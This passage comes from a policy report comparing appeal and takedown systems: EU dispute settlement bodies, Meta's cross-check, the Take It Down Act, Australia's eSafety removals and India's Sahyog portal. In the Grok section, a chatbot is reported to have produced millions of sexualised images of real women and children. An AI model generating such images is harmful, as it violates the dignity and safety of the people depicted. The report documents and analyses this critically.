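All four figures are correct, but the 14 per cent is slightly too low because the Centre had yet to decide roughly 2,100 of the eligible disputes. The 88 per cent is the most misleading. Suppose the Centre finds by default in favour of a woman who has lost her Instagram account. It tells both her and Meta, but nothing in the message shows that Meta made a mistake, because nobody at the Centre has seen what she posted. Meta can ignore the decision and leave her locked out. The Centre says it gets messages every week from users frustrated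 by this.

Even the 59 per cent may not be typical, since platforms mostly decide which posts the Centre sees. A company could send the cases it expected to win, though nobody has shown that any does. If a disputed post is still online, the Centre can open the user's link without the platform's help. It overturned 63 per cent of those decisions, compared with 52 per cent for posts that a platform had removed. Platforms' choice of cases might explain the gap, but stronger complaints about hateful posts might explain it just as well.

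### Suspended accounts

Account suspensions make up most of the default decisions. Based on approximate figures, the system treats the three main kinds of dispute differently.

| Dispute | Eligible | Default decisions | Reviewed | User won on review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform suspended the account | Over 5,000 | About 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% |
| Platform removed a post | 2,000 | 1,200 | 600 | 52% |
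| Platform left a post up | 5,000 | 1,100 | 2,100 | 63% |

Only about 50 people with a suspended account won after a review, roughly one in a hundred of those with an eligible dispute. Many others received a default decision. Yet individuals care most about suspensions. Hughes (2026), who runs the Centre, reports in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that suspensions account for two-thirds of eligible disputes from individual users. Losing an account can mean losing friends, photographs or an income.

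People outside the EU have even fewer options. The Oversight Board handles cases from around the world, but it did not take its first case about a disabled account until January 2026, when Meta referred one to it (Meta, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, 2026). The account had repeatedly posted visual threats against a journalist. The Board upheld the ban, but in June it criticised Meta's account bans for a lack of due process and poor support for people who appeal (Perez, *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency*, 2026). It recommended a dashboard that would show users their violations, penalties and options for appeal, and asked Meta to disclose when AI played a part in a decision (LatestLY, *Meta Oversight Board Criticises Opaque Account Suspension Process*). People banned by mistake will benefit only if Meta adopts this advice.

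### Organised groups

Disputes about posts that a platform left up come largely from organisations. Three organisations supplied more than 1,000 of the 2,907 disputes that the Centre reviewed: the Slovak online safety group digiQ, the Polish anti-racist association Never Again, and Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium. All three mostly reported hate speech. The Centre sided with them in 68 per cent of their cases, and in 84 per cent of digiQ's. Without their cases, the Centre's overall rate would be about 54 per cent instead of 59.

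Epp would predict this. The groups know the rules, write in languages that platforms moderate badly, choose their cases, and file in bulk. In March 2026 the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram after a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. By the time it reported, the Centre had reviewed 20 of them and sided with Vigilia Tech in every case.

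But the groups have won little in the cases themselves. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes brought by digiQ, Never Again and the Media Diversity Institute, and knew of only a handful that a platform had carried out. Platforms rejected the others or didn't reply, so most of the posts stayed online.

The groups have so far obtained no remedy, but they may gain more by using the decisions as evidence. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the wider risks their services create, and it lists carrying out the outside bodies' decisions as one way to do so. The Centre sent the three groups' cases to the European Commission and national regulators for a report on those risks. If regulators acted on the cases, people who never filed anything would also benefit, as Epp expects from organised litigation.

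Organisations that a regulator has recognised as trusted flaggers can also get faster treatment before any appeal, because platforms must give their reports priority. In digiQ's monitoring, platforms removed over 85 per cent of the illegal posts reported through channels for experts, while Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess an ordinary user's report (INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*).

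### Other dispute bodies

Very few users reach an outside body. Maynard counted 14,989 disputes across all such bodies in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 3,000 appeals that platforms decided. Of the 7,770 decided disputes, 85.5 per cent went against the platform. The European Commission's equivalent figure for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of the year was 52 per cent. Much of the rise is probably due to the default decisions that the Appeals Centre began issuing in large numbers in August 2025, rather than to platforms becoming so much worse in six months.

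*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, offers the best comparison. Two of them work for User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin, so they have an interest in showing that the system is useful, though some of their figures are unflattering. User Rights received 8,749 cases in 2025 and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of the cases it concluded. When it needed to see the content in disputes over restricted posts or accounts, it decided 66 per cent of them without seeing it, nearly always for the user. The 84.4 per cent figure therefore has the same weakness as the Appeals Centre's 88 per cent.

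User Rights tracks what platforms do after its decisions better than most dispute bodies do. The final treatment of the post or account matched its decision in 64.9 per cent of cases overall, but in about 90 per cent at TikTok and about 13 per cent at Meta. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so nothing had to change. Complainants got what they asked for in 69 per cent of cases at TikTok, 53 per cent at LinkedIn and below 7 per cent at Meta. A user with a good case therefore gains a lot or very little depending on which company suspended her, and a high win rate at the dispute body doesn't help her predict which.

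Some platforms correct a mistake as soon as they receive a dispute. This happened in 35.8 per cent of the cases User Rights completed, and in 16 of the 165 that a Slovak body, the Central European Appeals Hub, concluded. These users benefit even though no outside body rules on their case.

The smaller bodies had mixed results. HateAid took 50 disputes about illegal posts to four of them, and half were still undecided after 90 days. ADROIT in Malta had decided none of its 11, and Austria's RTR had decided one of 14. RTR reports that a complicated process for connecting to platforms held up about 44 per cent of its admissible cases, so it isn't solely responsible for the delay. User Rights found in HateAid's favour in every case it closed, and 73 per cent of the posts came down. Across all four bodies, platforms removed about 65 per cent of the posts they were told to remove. After every report,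 appeal and dispute, 57 per cent of the original 301 posts were gone.

### Who pays

Users pay nothing at the Appeals Centre or User Rights and a small filing fee at the Hungarian body, while platforms bear the cost. According to its first transparency report, the Appeals Centre started with a one-time grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board and now charges the platform for each dispute it decides.

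Users choose the body that hears their appeal, whereas in American arbitration the company picks the provider. A body that wants more cases therefore has a reason to please users, and critics could fairly ask whether this explains some of the 85.5 per cent. To limit the problem, the DSA requires that members' pay not depend on the outcome. The Appeals Centre also ruled for the platform in 41 per cent of the cases it reviewed, which a body trying to attract complainants might not have done.

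So far, the fees haven't prevented thousands of default decisions, although they might be expected to make platforms cooperate or at least make fewer mistakes. For a large company, paying the fee and ignoring the result may be cheaper than building a system that can find every disputed post.

### Why platforms don't send the content

YouTube sent the Appeals Centre nothing during its first ten months, so the Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). YouTube said the Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards and that it would not share users' data without a GDPR-compliant agreement, according to Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (2025). Platforms do have to protect such data, but the Centre's chief executive told Jahangir that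 Meta, TikTok and Pinterest had signed agreements in much less time than the year the Centre had spent talking to YouTube. YouTube has since signed an agreement and begun to send content, but it still maintains that comments fall outside the DSA.

In other cases the platform says it can't find the post, even though the user has supplied the details the platform and the Centre agreed would be enough. Old moderation records can be hard to trace, so the claim may often be true, but it is less convincing as a long-term excuse because the company designed the records.

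For suspended accounts, platforms sometimes send only the biography from the user's profile, which doesn't help. They have also argued that the outside bodies can't hear disputes over bans for repeatedly sharing harmful posts. The Centre disagrees. Platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the Commission are working on common standards, which might settle the question.

Platforms can also avoid outside review by not telling users about it. The law requires them to mention the dispute bodies, but the Centre's chief executive thinks some platforms attract far fewer disputes than others mainly because of the quality of their notices. TikTok promised the bodies a clearer notice by the end of 2025 and then didn't answer their follow-up. The Commission has also criticised platforms' reporting and appeal systems in preliminary findings, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent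 of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

### Prominent accounts

When Meta's systems flag a post, Meta normally removes it and the user has to appeal. Under a programme called cross-check, which Meta has run since 2013, flagged posts by users on certain lists stay up while staff review them again.

Meta's cross-check lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities in October 2021, according to its *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. They included politicians, publishers, human rights defenders and "advertisers of high value", whom Meta listed partly to protect its revenue. Meta argues that everyone on the lists is subject to the same rules, and that wrongly removing a page with millions of followers also harms the followers. The extra check protects dissidents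 on the lists whose opponents report their posts in bulk.

The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, concluded that the programme served business interests more directly than human rights. A decision on a listed user's post took more than five days on average, and the post could keep spreading in the meantime. Staff could also apply exceptions to the rules that they rarely considered for ordinary users' posts. Business partners had a clear way onto the lists, while journalists and campaigners did not. Meta couldn't show the Board that it tracked whether cross-check produced more accurate decisions than its normal process.

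Meta accepted many of the Oversight Board's recommendations on cross-check but refused to reveal who was in the programme (Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program*). The Board has since reported that a list of exemptions from enforcement shrank by more than half and that Meta cleared the backlog of reviews. Cross-check was still running in 2025. According to Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Meta's staff asked the Board that March how to extend it to more users, and the company put more money into a system that sends doubtful cases to several reviewers and follows the majority. That system could help people who have never been on a list. The lists give their members the kind of trust that Galanter's small claims clerk gave the big creditors. Business partners also have their own contacts at Meta.

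### Decisions by AI chatbot providers

The outside bodies already hear disputes about AI-made posts. In March 2026 a media charity asked the Appeals Centre to review a TikTok video that used AI to fake a newsreader's words about Russian missiles. The Centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April.

Chatbot users may not have these appeal rights. The DSA gives them to users of online platforms, which store what users supply and spread it to the public. A chatbot that answers one person in private doesn't obviously do that, though a public gallery of users' AI pictures might qualify. The European Commission's list of certified bodies covers social networks, marketplaces, dating apps, Google Maps and many other services, but it names no chatbot provider. Two of the bodies have remits broad enough to test whether chatbots qualify, since ADROIT accepts disputes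 about any online platform and the Hungarian body lists "all types of disputes".

Meta's Oversight Board could in principle review AI companies' decisions if they invited it to. In *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta calls the Board an increasingly industry-wide resource, and *Meta Oversight Board marks five years* (Particle News) reports that it has had early talks with other technology companies about sharing its expertise. For now, if a provider closes a translator's chatbot account after mistakenly accusing her of misuse, she can ask it to reconsider. If it refuses, she may have a case under contract or privacy law, but she has no certified body to turn to, and the provider has no duty to publish how many such users appealed or won.

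## Whether people depicted in intimate images benefit from removal laws

Of all removal systems, those for intimate images posted without consent should be the most likely to favour individuals. A woman who finds such a picture of herself online can see the harm and can usually show that the picture is of her, and the remedy is to delete a file. She has much less to argue about than a user who thinks a platform banned her by mistake and has to argue about rules the platform wrote.

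Many people need such a system. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) cites government figures showing that more than 2.3 million American women have had intimate images shared without their consent. AI is adding to the problem because an app can now turn a photograph of a face into a realistic nude within minutes.

### What the Take It Down Act requires

The American law on these images, U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), has two main parts. The first, which took effect immediately, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish them, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. The second requires platforms to remove the images on request. Platforms had a year to prepare, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing this requirement on May 19, 2026.

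The person in the image can file a request if her face or another feature, such as a birthmark, makes her recognisable. She can also authorise someone to file it for her. The request must be in writing and contain four things:

1. her signature, which can be electronic;
2. enough information for the platform to find the image;
3. a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any information that helps the platform to check;
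4. her contact details.

The person depicted doesn't need a lawyer or have to show that the image harmed her. The platform must remove it as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at the latest. Within that time, it must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove any identical copies it knows of, so she doesn't have to report each one. The law firm Orrick notes in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that nobody yet knows what "reasonable efforts" means.

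The Act covers AI-made pictures that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. It applies to public sites and apps that mainly host material posted by users, and to sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It exempts email, internet providers and sites that mostly publish material they choose themselves. A platform that breaks the rules may have to pay $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC.

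### What the Act leaves out

The Act gives a user whose picture is removed no right to be notified, to file a counter-notice or to appeal. It also has no penalty for a false request, whereas the sender of a copyright notice must swear that at least part of the notice is true.

The person depicted also has few rights if the platform refuses her request. The Act doesn't let her sue the platform or appeal. She can report it to the FTC, but the FTC tells victims that only platforms can remove images and that its own job is to make platforms comply. A report may therefore lead to an investigation while her picture stays online. In this respect, a report resembles a complaint under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act.

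The Act also does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they grant or how long they take. In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, asked platforms to publish these numbers voluntarily. She also wanted to know how many removals they later reverse and which companies file requests for other people.

### The first months of enforcement

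In the week before the deadline, the FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies, including Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the law. It then opened a website for complaints. On May 20 it sent warnings to 12 "nudify" sites, whose software makes nude pictures from ordinary photographs. In September it was still urging victims to report platforms, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). But it does not appear to have published how many complaints it has received, or to have sued any platform for failing to remove an image.

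Limited funding may be part of the reason. In May 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress that the agency would need a separate computer system to store the images during investigations. Biometric Update's *FTC chief warns deepfake takedown law requires urgent infrastructure overhaul* reports that the agency's budget was flat at $425.7 million.

Most large platforms now have a form for reporting AI-made nudes. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 platforms in the week before the law's deadline. The check found a way to report these images on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some of the forms were hard to find, and Bluesky seemed to accept reports only from people with an account.

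Checking that a platform has a reporting form reveals little about what happens after someone fills it in. Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process at seven services, including Instagram, Reddit, X and Google Search, and found that most leave a reported picture visible instead of removing it as a precaution. Victims had to look at the abusive material again to report it, and rarely heard from a person afterwards. Some processes hid the picture only from the woman who had reported it. Edelman's theory predicts that officials will accept forms like these as compliance, though the FTC has advised platforms to give each request a number and explain any refusal.

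A 2024 experiment suggests that the threat of a penalty could make platforms more likely to remove intimate images. Researchers at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-made nudes on X and reported half as copyright violations and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, and none of the others within three weeks. At the time, X risked damages if it ignored a copyright notice, but little if it ignored a report of non-consensual nudity. The Act was meant to close that gap, and repeating the experiment now would show whether it has.

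Prosecutors have more results to show than the FTC. James Strahler, who had more than 100 AI models available on his phone, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) by NCOSE, a campaign group that supported the law. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a judge sentenced him in September to 15 years for crimes that also included threats of violence. The Act's maximum is two or three years per offence, so much of the sentence presumably came from his other crimes.

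A conviction can also bring victims money, because the Act requires the court to order restitution. But prosecutors decide which cases to bring, and a prison sentence doesn't delete the copies that other people have saved.

### Having someone else do the work

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, a person shown in an intimate image, including an altered one, can report it directly to the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator. The Commissioner's staff contact the platform or website and can order it to remove the image, normally within 24 hours. They can also order the person who posted the image to take it down. Anyone who receives an order can ask a tribunal to review it, and anyone who ignores one risks a civil penalty.

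The Commissioner's office received about 9,000 reports of image-based abuse in the year to June 2023, roughly twice as many as the year before. By its own figures, the office has succeeded in around 90 per cent of the cases in which staff sought to have images removed. Many reports concern blackmailers who have threatened to post an image but haven't yet done so.

Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline does similar work without any legal power. Its staff report images to platforms for victims, and the charity that runs it says it has removed more than 200,000 images, over 90 per cent of those it reported. The staff deal with the same companies every week and know how to word a request. Galanter expected repeat players to have these advantages, and the helpline gives one-shotters the benefit of them for free. The victims it helps may also be easier to help than average, since they knew enough to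 call.

The helpline also runs StopNCII, the only one of these services that can help before anyone has posted the picture. According to the FTC, the victim selects the picture on her own phone or computer, and the software turns it into a "digital fingerprint", a code calculated from the file. She sends only the fingerprint. Participating platforms compare it with uploads and block any match. The service requires her to have a copy of the picture, and platforms that don't take part will not block it.

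The three approaches require different amounts of work from the victim. Suppose a man posts one picture of his former girlfriend on four platforms and two forums. Under the American law, she has to find all six copies, submit six requests, track six deadlines and report each failure to the FTC. In Australia, she also has to find the copies, but she can send the six addresses to one office, where a paid official deals with the six companies. If she has the picture and fears that he will post it, she can register one digital fingerprint of it and may never have to see it online.

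Victims who don't know about the free services may pay for help. The Indicator article describes a review of search results in which ads for paid services appeared above the platforms' own forms. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) sued a firm that it accuses of misleading victims of sextortion (blackmail over intimate images) into believing that it would identify the criminals and stop the attacks. Firms like this can profit when people have to organise their own removals, though the case isn't about the removal duty.

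This evidence supports both Galanter and Epp. A fixed deadline removes the platform's advantage from delay, as Galanter's theory would suggest. The two services with experienced staff report high removal rates, which fits Epp's view that support matters more than the wording of a right. The comparison would be stronger if American platforms published their removal rates.

### The Grok images

In late 2025 X added an image-editing feature from the chatbot Grok to its main interface. Harlan and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images of adults and children within days. Many showed women in bikinis they had never worn. Suppose one woman found 40 different pictures of herself on X, 30 showing her in a bikini and 10 that were realistic nudes.

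| Route | 30 bikini pictures | 10 nude pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Request to X under the Take It Down Act | Nothing, because the Act doesn't count them as intimate images | No duty to remove them until May 19, 2026; removal within 48 hours since then |
| Complaint to the FTC | Nothing under this Act | Two reports, and no promise of removal |
| Prosecution of the users | Not a crime under this Act | Possible, with restitution after a conviction |
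| eSafety Commissioner, if she lived in Australia | An order only if the picture met the legal definition | An order to remove them, normally within 24 hours |
| Image matching | Little help, since the service is for intimate images | Blocks copies on participating platforms, but no new pictures |

The FTC accepts up to five images per report, so the victim would need to file two. The duty to remove copies would not help her much either, since all 40 pictures differ. Grok could make another ten while she filled in the forms. Pfefferkorn supports the aim of the law but also argues that generative AI lets abusers work much faster than victims can file.

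None of the routes in the table requires xAI, Grok's developer, to make Grok refuse the next request. People who say that Grok made such images of them are suing xAI, and in July 2026 Techdirt reported that xAI was itself suing a user over sexual images of children. Minnesota took a more direct approach by banning "nudification" technology. xAI challenged the ban in court, and Techdirt, though critical of the company, thought the law was so broad that the challenge was justified. A narrower ban could protect women who never find the pictures and so can't ask for their removal.

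### False requests and small platforms

Some of the sharpest criticism of the removal duty comes from people who help victims. Harlan and colleagues quote a warning from the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a national helpline for victims, that the law is "highly susceptible to abuse". For example, a hostile stranger could get videos that a performer sells of herself taken down by signing a request in her name. Other critics worry about the law's effect on transgender people, and on news photographs and satire that include nudity.

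Platforms have the same reason to comply with doubtful removal requests as with doubtful copyright notices. Suppose a small forum with two volunteers receives a doubtful request. They think there is a 1-in-20 chance that it is valid, and a 1-in-100 chance that the FTC would pursue them for ignoring a valid request. The expected fine for leaving the picture up is about $27 (0.05 × 0.01 × $53,088). That is more than the picture is worth to them, so they remove it. A company with lawyers and matching software can examine requests more closely.

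Defenders can answer that victims were worse off before the Act. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law*, by NNEDV, an American network of domestic violence organisations, describes removal under the old system as long and often fruitless. The Act also protects platforms only when they remove an image in good faith and the facts make the unlawful publication "apparent", so the protection doesn't cover every removal. A copyright-style counter-notice would be dangerous because it could put a victim and her abuser in direct contact.

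A better safeguard would let the person who posted the picture appeal to someone neutral while the picture stayed down. Australia's tribunal offers a version of this. Critics of the American law are right that it needs such a safeguard, but without figures on false requests, nobody can say how often posters would use it.

### Political enforcement and foreign sites

Only the FTC can enforce the removal duty, so victims depend on its priorities. Pfefferkorn expects platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X, to face few consequences, and others to hurry to look cooperative. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law for himself too. Techdirt reported that the FTC sued a transgender health non-profit in June 2026, a month after a federal court found that the agency's investigation of the group violated the First Amendment.

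The FTC did send X the same letter as its competitors, and the Act passed with support from both parties. The agency has apparently not yet sued any platform under the Act, so it has no record of lawsuits that could show favouritism or reassure victims. If victims could sue platforms themselves, they would depend less on the agency, though only those who could find a lawyer would benefit. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill that NCOSE supports, would let victims of AI-made images sue the people who distribute them, but not the platforms.

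Removal laws are harder to enforce against foreign sites. Ferguson has said that overseas scam call centres "don't bat an eye" at the FTC's civil powers, according to CyberScoop, and the operators of a pornography site with no American staff or money may be just as unconcerned. In Australia, Anthony Rotondo, who posted deepfake pornography of Australian women, told the Commissioner that her removal notice meant nothing to him because he didn't live there. A federal court ordered him to pay A$343,500 in September 2025, but the case had taken about two years.

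Criminal law can sometimes go further. In June 2026 American authorities seized the web domains of two sites that published hundreds of thousands of deepfake images and videos, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* credits Italian police with raising the alarm. The seizure helped every woman on the sites, including those who had never filed a request. But these women were actresses, athletes, royalty and heads of state. A private person whose picture is on an obscure foreign site will find it much harder to get police in three countries to act.

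## What governments gain from removal and reporting systems

Since February 2026, platforms in India have had three hours to obey a government takedown order, whereas the Take It Down Act gives American platforms up to 48 hours to remove an intimate picture after the person in it asks. By August 2026, X had twice notified Sachin Gupta, a freelance journalist in India, that local police wanted one of his posts removed. One post showed a Hindu activist announcing a ritual at an Islamic seminary, and the other showed pilgrims blocking a highway. Gupta says in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* that police inspectors sent both requests and that senior officers in the two districts knew nothing about them.

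### Why governments may be the main winners

Governments are repeat players at least as much as any company. The most active send thousands of requests and employ people to do it. Governments also write the laws that platforms have to follow.

Platforms also need governments' goodwill, because a government can block them. In August 2026, Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security told Meta to limit the spread of Threads posts about a 2025 traffic incident. The posts broke none of Meta's rules. Meta explains in its *Case studies* that it removed the topic from the app's trending list in Vietnam to keep Threads available there. The ministry also wanted Meta to restrict 100 pages and profiles linked to overseas political groups and activists. Meta temporarily blocked 23 and left the rest alone, so even a government that can block a service doesn't always get everything it asks for.

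Officials can also use the forms that platforms built for the public. Yahoo's *Government Removal Requests* explains that if an agency uses the ordinary "Report Abuse" link, the company can't tell who sent the report and leaves it out of its statistics.

### Why the number of requests proves little

Many official requests protect people who would never have filed one themselves. Google describes eight requests from Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre about adverts, email accounts and websites. It acted on five and asked for more information about the rest. People about to lose their savings to a fake advert don't know they should report it, so the state acts on their behalf, as Australia's eSafety Commissioner does for people shown in intimate images.

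Democratic governments answer to courts, and some of their strongest powers are narrow. EU law lets authorities order platforms to withhold terrorist content within an hour. X's *TERREG Report 2025* lists three accounts and 12 posts that X removed under such orders that year.

Maynard found in *Three Things Worth Noticing in the Google Removal Request Data* that France, Germany, India and Brazil dominate the requests about defamation. All four have active courts that regularly order removals. A narrower group of countries, with different records on press freedom, sends a disproportionate share of the requests about criticism of the government. A large total may therefore come from active courts or from officials who are sensitive to criticism.

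### Orders, referrals and personal complaints

A government can act in three ways, and each leaves a different trace.

A **binding order** relies on a law that requires the platform to act. *How we assess reports of content violating local law* describes Meta's procedure. If a post breaks a country's law but not Meta's own rules, Meta blocks it only in that country, notifies the user, and usually names the authority that requested the block.

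In a **referral**, an agency asks a platform to apply the platform's own rules to a post. Meta first checks every government request against its own rules. If the post breaks them, Meta removes it worldwide and does not count the removal in its report on government restrictions.

Automattic, which owns WordPress.com and Tumblr, received 171 government demands in the first half of 2025. It removed something for breaking its own policies in 85 per cent of cases, and solely because of the demand in 4 per cent. A report that counted only legal removals would therefore show governments succeeding in 4 per cent of cases, when they got something removed in up to 89 per cent. In the company's defence, material that really breaks its rules should come down whoever reports it.

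A **personal complaint** comes from an official acting on their own behalf. Google's *What is a content removal request?* puts these in a separate category, which also covers former politicians and candidates. Google generally leaves it to courts to decide what is defamatory and may reject an agency's informal letter alleging defamation. But an official with a grievance can also complain in an official capacity. The Wire's *India now among countries where Facebook, Instagram can automatically restrict content* describes a complaint about an account for "defaming content about prominent persons such as the Chief Minister of Goa". The complaint cited no individual post, and the account is now blocked in India.

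### Volumes and compliance by country

Companies count different things, so the table is better for comparing countries within one company than for comparing companies. Meta's figures come from Fathima Zahra H's *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh*. X's come from The Washington Times (2024), Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey ranks second globally in requests for content removal from X* and, for India, LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. The figures for Kenya come from TV47's *Google rejects nearly 62% of Kenyan government’s request to take down content*.

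| Company and period | Country | Government requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, January–June 2026 | Indonesia | – | 20.6 million items restricted |
| | India | – | 5.44 million items restricted |
| | South Korea | – | About 410,000 items restricted |
| X, January–June 2025 | India | 29,118 | Complied with 91% |
| X, January–June 2024 | Japan | 46,648 | Complied with 79% |
| | Turkey | Just over 9,000 | Complied with 68% |
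| | South Korea | – | Complied with 73% |
| | EU | – | Complied with 80% |
| Google, January–June 2025 | Kenya | 42 | Refused 62% |

In 2024, X complied with requests from Japan and the EU more often than with those from Turkey. A high compliance rate may therefore mean that the requests were well founded, so it is not good evidence of bullying. But X's overall rate also rose from 51 per cent in 2021 to 71 per cent in early 2024, after Elon Musk bought the company, and governments' requests are unlikely to have improved that much in three years.

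Google's worldwide total for government removal requests fell by 11 per cent to 679,315 in the first half of 2025, according to TechTrendsKE's *Political Speech Sits at the Center of Kenya’s Dispute With Google*. That figure probably counts the items named in requests, since one request can name several. The Daily Star's *Bangladesh made 279 requests for content removal in first half of 2025* (2025) reports that Bangladesh's 279 requests to Google in the same months covered 1,023 items.

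### India's Sahyog portal

Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) describes two legal routes for removing posts in India. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the government order posts blocked on specified grounds, with procedural safeguards added by rules from 2009. Section 79 protects platforms from liability for what users post, but a platform can lose that protection if officials notify it of unlawful content and it doesn't act. Officials send these notices through Sahyog, a portal set up by a cybercrime centre under the Home Ministry.

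X sued, arguing that Section 79 doesn't let individual officers order removals and that only Section 69A does. In September 2025, a Karnataka High Court judge dismissed the case. In his 351-page judgment, he called the portal "an instrument of public good", according to The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal*. He also found that X intended to defy Indian law. X appealed and cited its 91 per cent compliance rate to dispute this.

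The appeal has since stalled. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* reports that on July 22, 2026 the Supreme Court paused four cases, including X's, after the government asked to have them transferred there. The comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani had brought two of the others. Benwal (2026) reports in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* that the Bombay High Court adjourned both indefinitely in September. The delay benefits the government because the portal still works in the meantime.

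#### The three-hour deadline

In February 2026, India's government cut the time for obeying a takedown order from 36 hours to three. It also added duties on AI-made media and required platforms to automatically block identical copies of flagged items. X had received about 160 requests a day from the government in early 2025. A company with three hours to respond to each request has little time to check whether it is lawful and a strong incentive to comply without checking.

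Meta's restrictions in India rose from 41,400 items in the second half of 2025 to 5.44 million in the first half of 2026. Meta attributes most of the increase to automated compliance rather than a matching rise in orders. An official who gets one video blocked now gets copies of it blocked too. Mishra (2026), in *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months*, reports that Indian authorities asked platforms to remove 244,000 items between March and July, and that state governments sent 82 per cent of the requests. Even if every request had gone to Meta, the company would have restricted about 22 items per request, though this ratio is rough because the periods only partly overlap.

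The government's press office says that most removals in the past two years concerned financial fraud, child abuse material and offences against women and children. The Software Freedom Law Centre (SFLC), a digital-rights group, found that most of the content removed after youth protests in May 2026 was political. Both can be true, since they cover different periods. A senior official at the technology ministry told Business Today, in *'We do not censor content'* (2026), that platforms make most removals themselves. That answer is incomplete because, as Automattic's figures show, a removal under a company's own rules may have begun with an official's request.

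The Sahyog portal could do a lot of good. In an October 2026 order on child abuse material, *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs S. Harish* (2026), the Supreme Court of India discussed a national database for finding and removing such images, and the need for proper notice and a way to complain. Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026) reported that the judges expected more from Sahyog than it can do at present.

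### What Indian users get

Indian users can complain to a grievance officer at each large platform. In the month to November 25, 2025, X received 1,323 reports through this channel and acted on at least 374, or 28 per cent (X, 2025). Earlier that year, it acted on 91 per cent of the government's requests. The gap exaggerates the difference in treatment, because X says that many users' reports are invalid and that the true number of successful reports is higher. Users had more success reporting manipulated media, which made up 35 per cent of reports but 65 per cent of the actions X took.

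Users in India who disagree with a platform's decision can appeal online to a Grievance Appellate Committee set up by the central government. *The Grievance Appellate Committee* (Saumya, 2026) describes how SFLC used this process to challenge hate speech. But the committee had been closing appeals over suspended accounts when the platform sent it no information. In October 2026, the Delhi High Court ruled that it could not do this, according to *GAC Can't Reject Account Suspension Appeals Due to Lack of Information* (Thapliyal, 2026). In Europe, by contrast, the user wins when a platform does not respond, though only on paper.

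People whose posts the government has blocked have even less information and recourse. Raman Kumar, an Instagram user in Delhi, had a video about quotas for lower-caste women blocked. He did not learn why or who had requested the block, and he had no way to appeal, according to Surya and Usmani in *Blocked, never told why*. Surya and Usmani received no answer to their own freedom-of-information request about Sahyog. Meta advises affected users to ask the regulator whether they can appeal.

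Courts sometimes help users a little. In April 2026, the Delhi High Court (2026) let one X user submit a request to a government committee, but in the same order left the ministry free to monitor the user's posts.

The power of an official notice also attracts impostors. In November, X told the Delhi High Court that takedown notices against two digital-rights groups, SFLC and the Internet Freedom Foundation, had come from someone posing as the Delhi Police (Thapliyal, 2026, *Takedown Notices Sent To IFF, SFLC Were Fake*).

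The Indian record supports Galanter's view more strongly than most of the company evidence does. The state wins more of its requests, changed the rules in its own favour, and has kept using the portal while the challenges are pending. In August 2026 it also asked Meta to align its content policies with Indian law and cultural context, though it denied wanting an overhaul of the algorithms (Telangana Today's *Government asks Meta to align content policies with Indian laws* (2026)). If Meta agrees, future removals will count as Meta's decisions.

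### Trusted flaggers in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to prioritise reports from trusted flaggers, but platforms still decide whether to remove the reported item. A national regulator can grant trusted flagger status to an organisation that has expertise in illegal content, is independent of the platforms and reports accurately. The regulator can withdraw it if the organisation sends too many poor notices. Trusted flaggers must publish yearly reports on the notices they sent and what platforms did in response.

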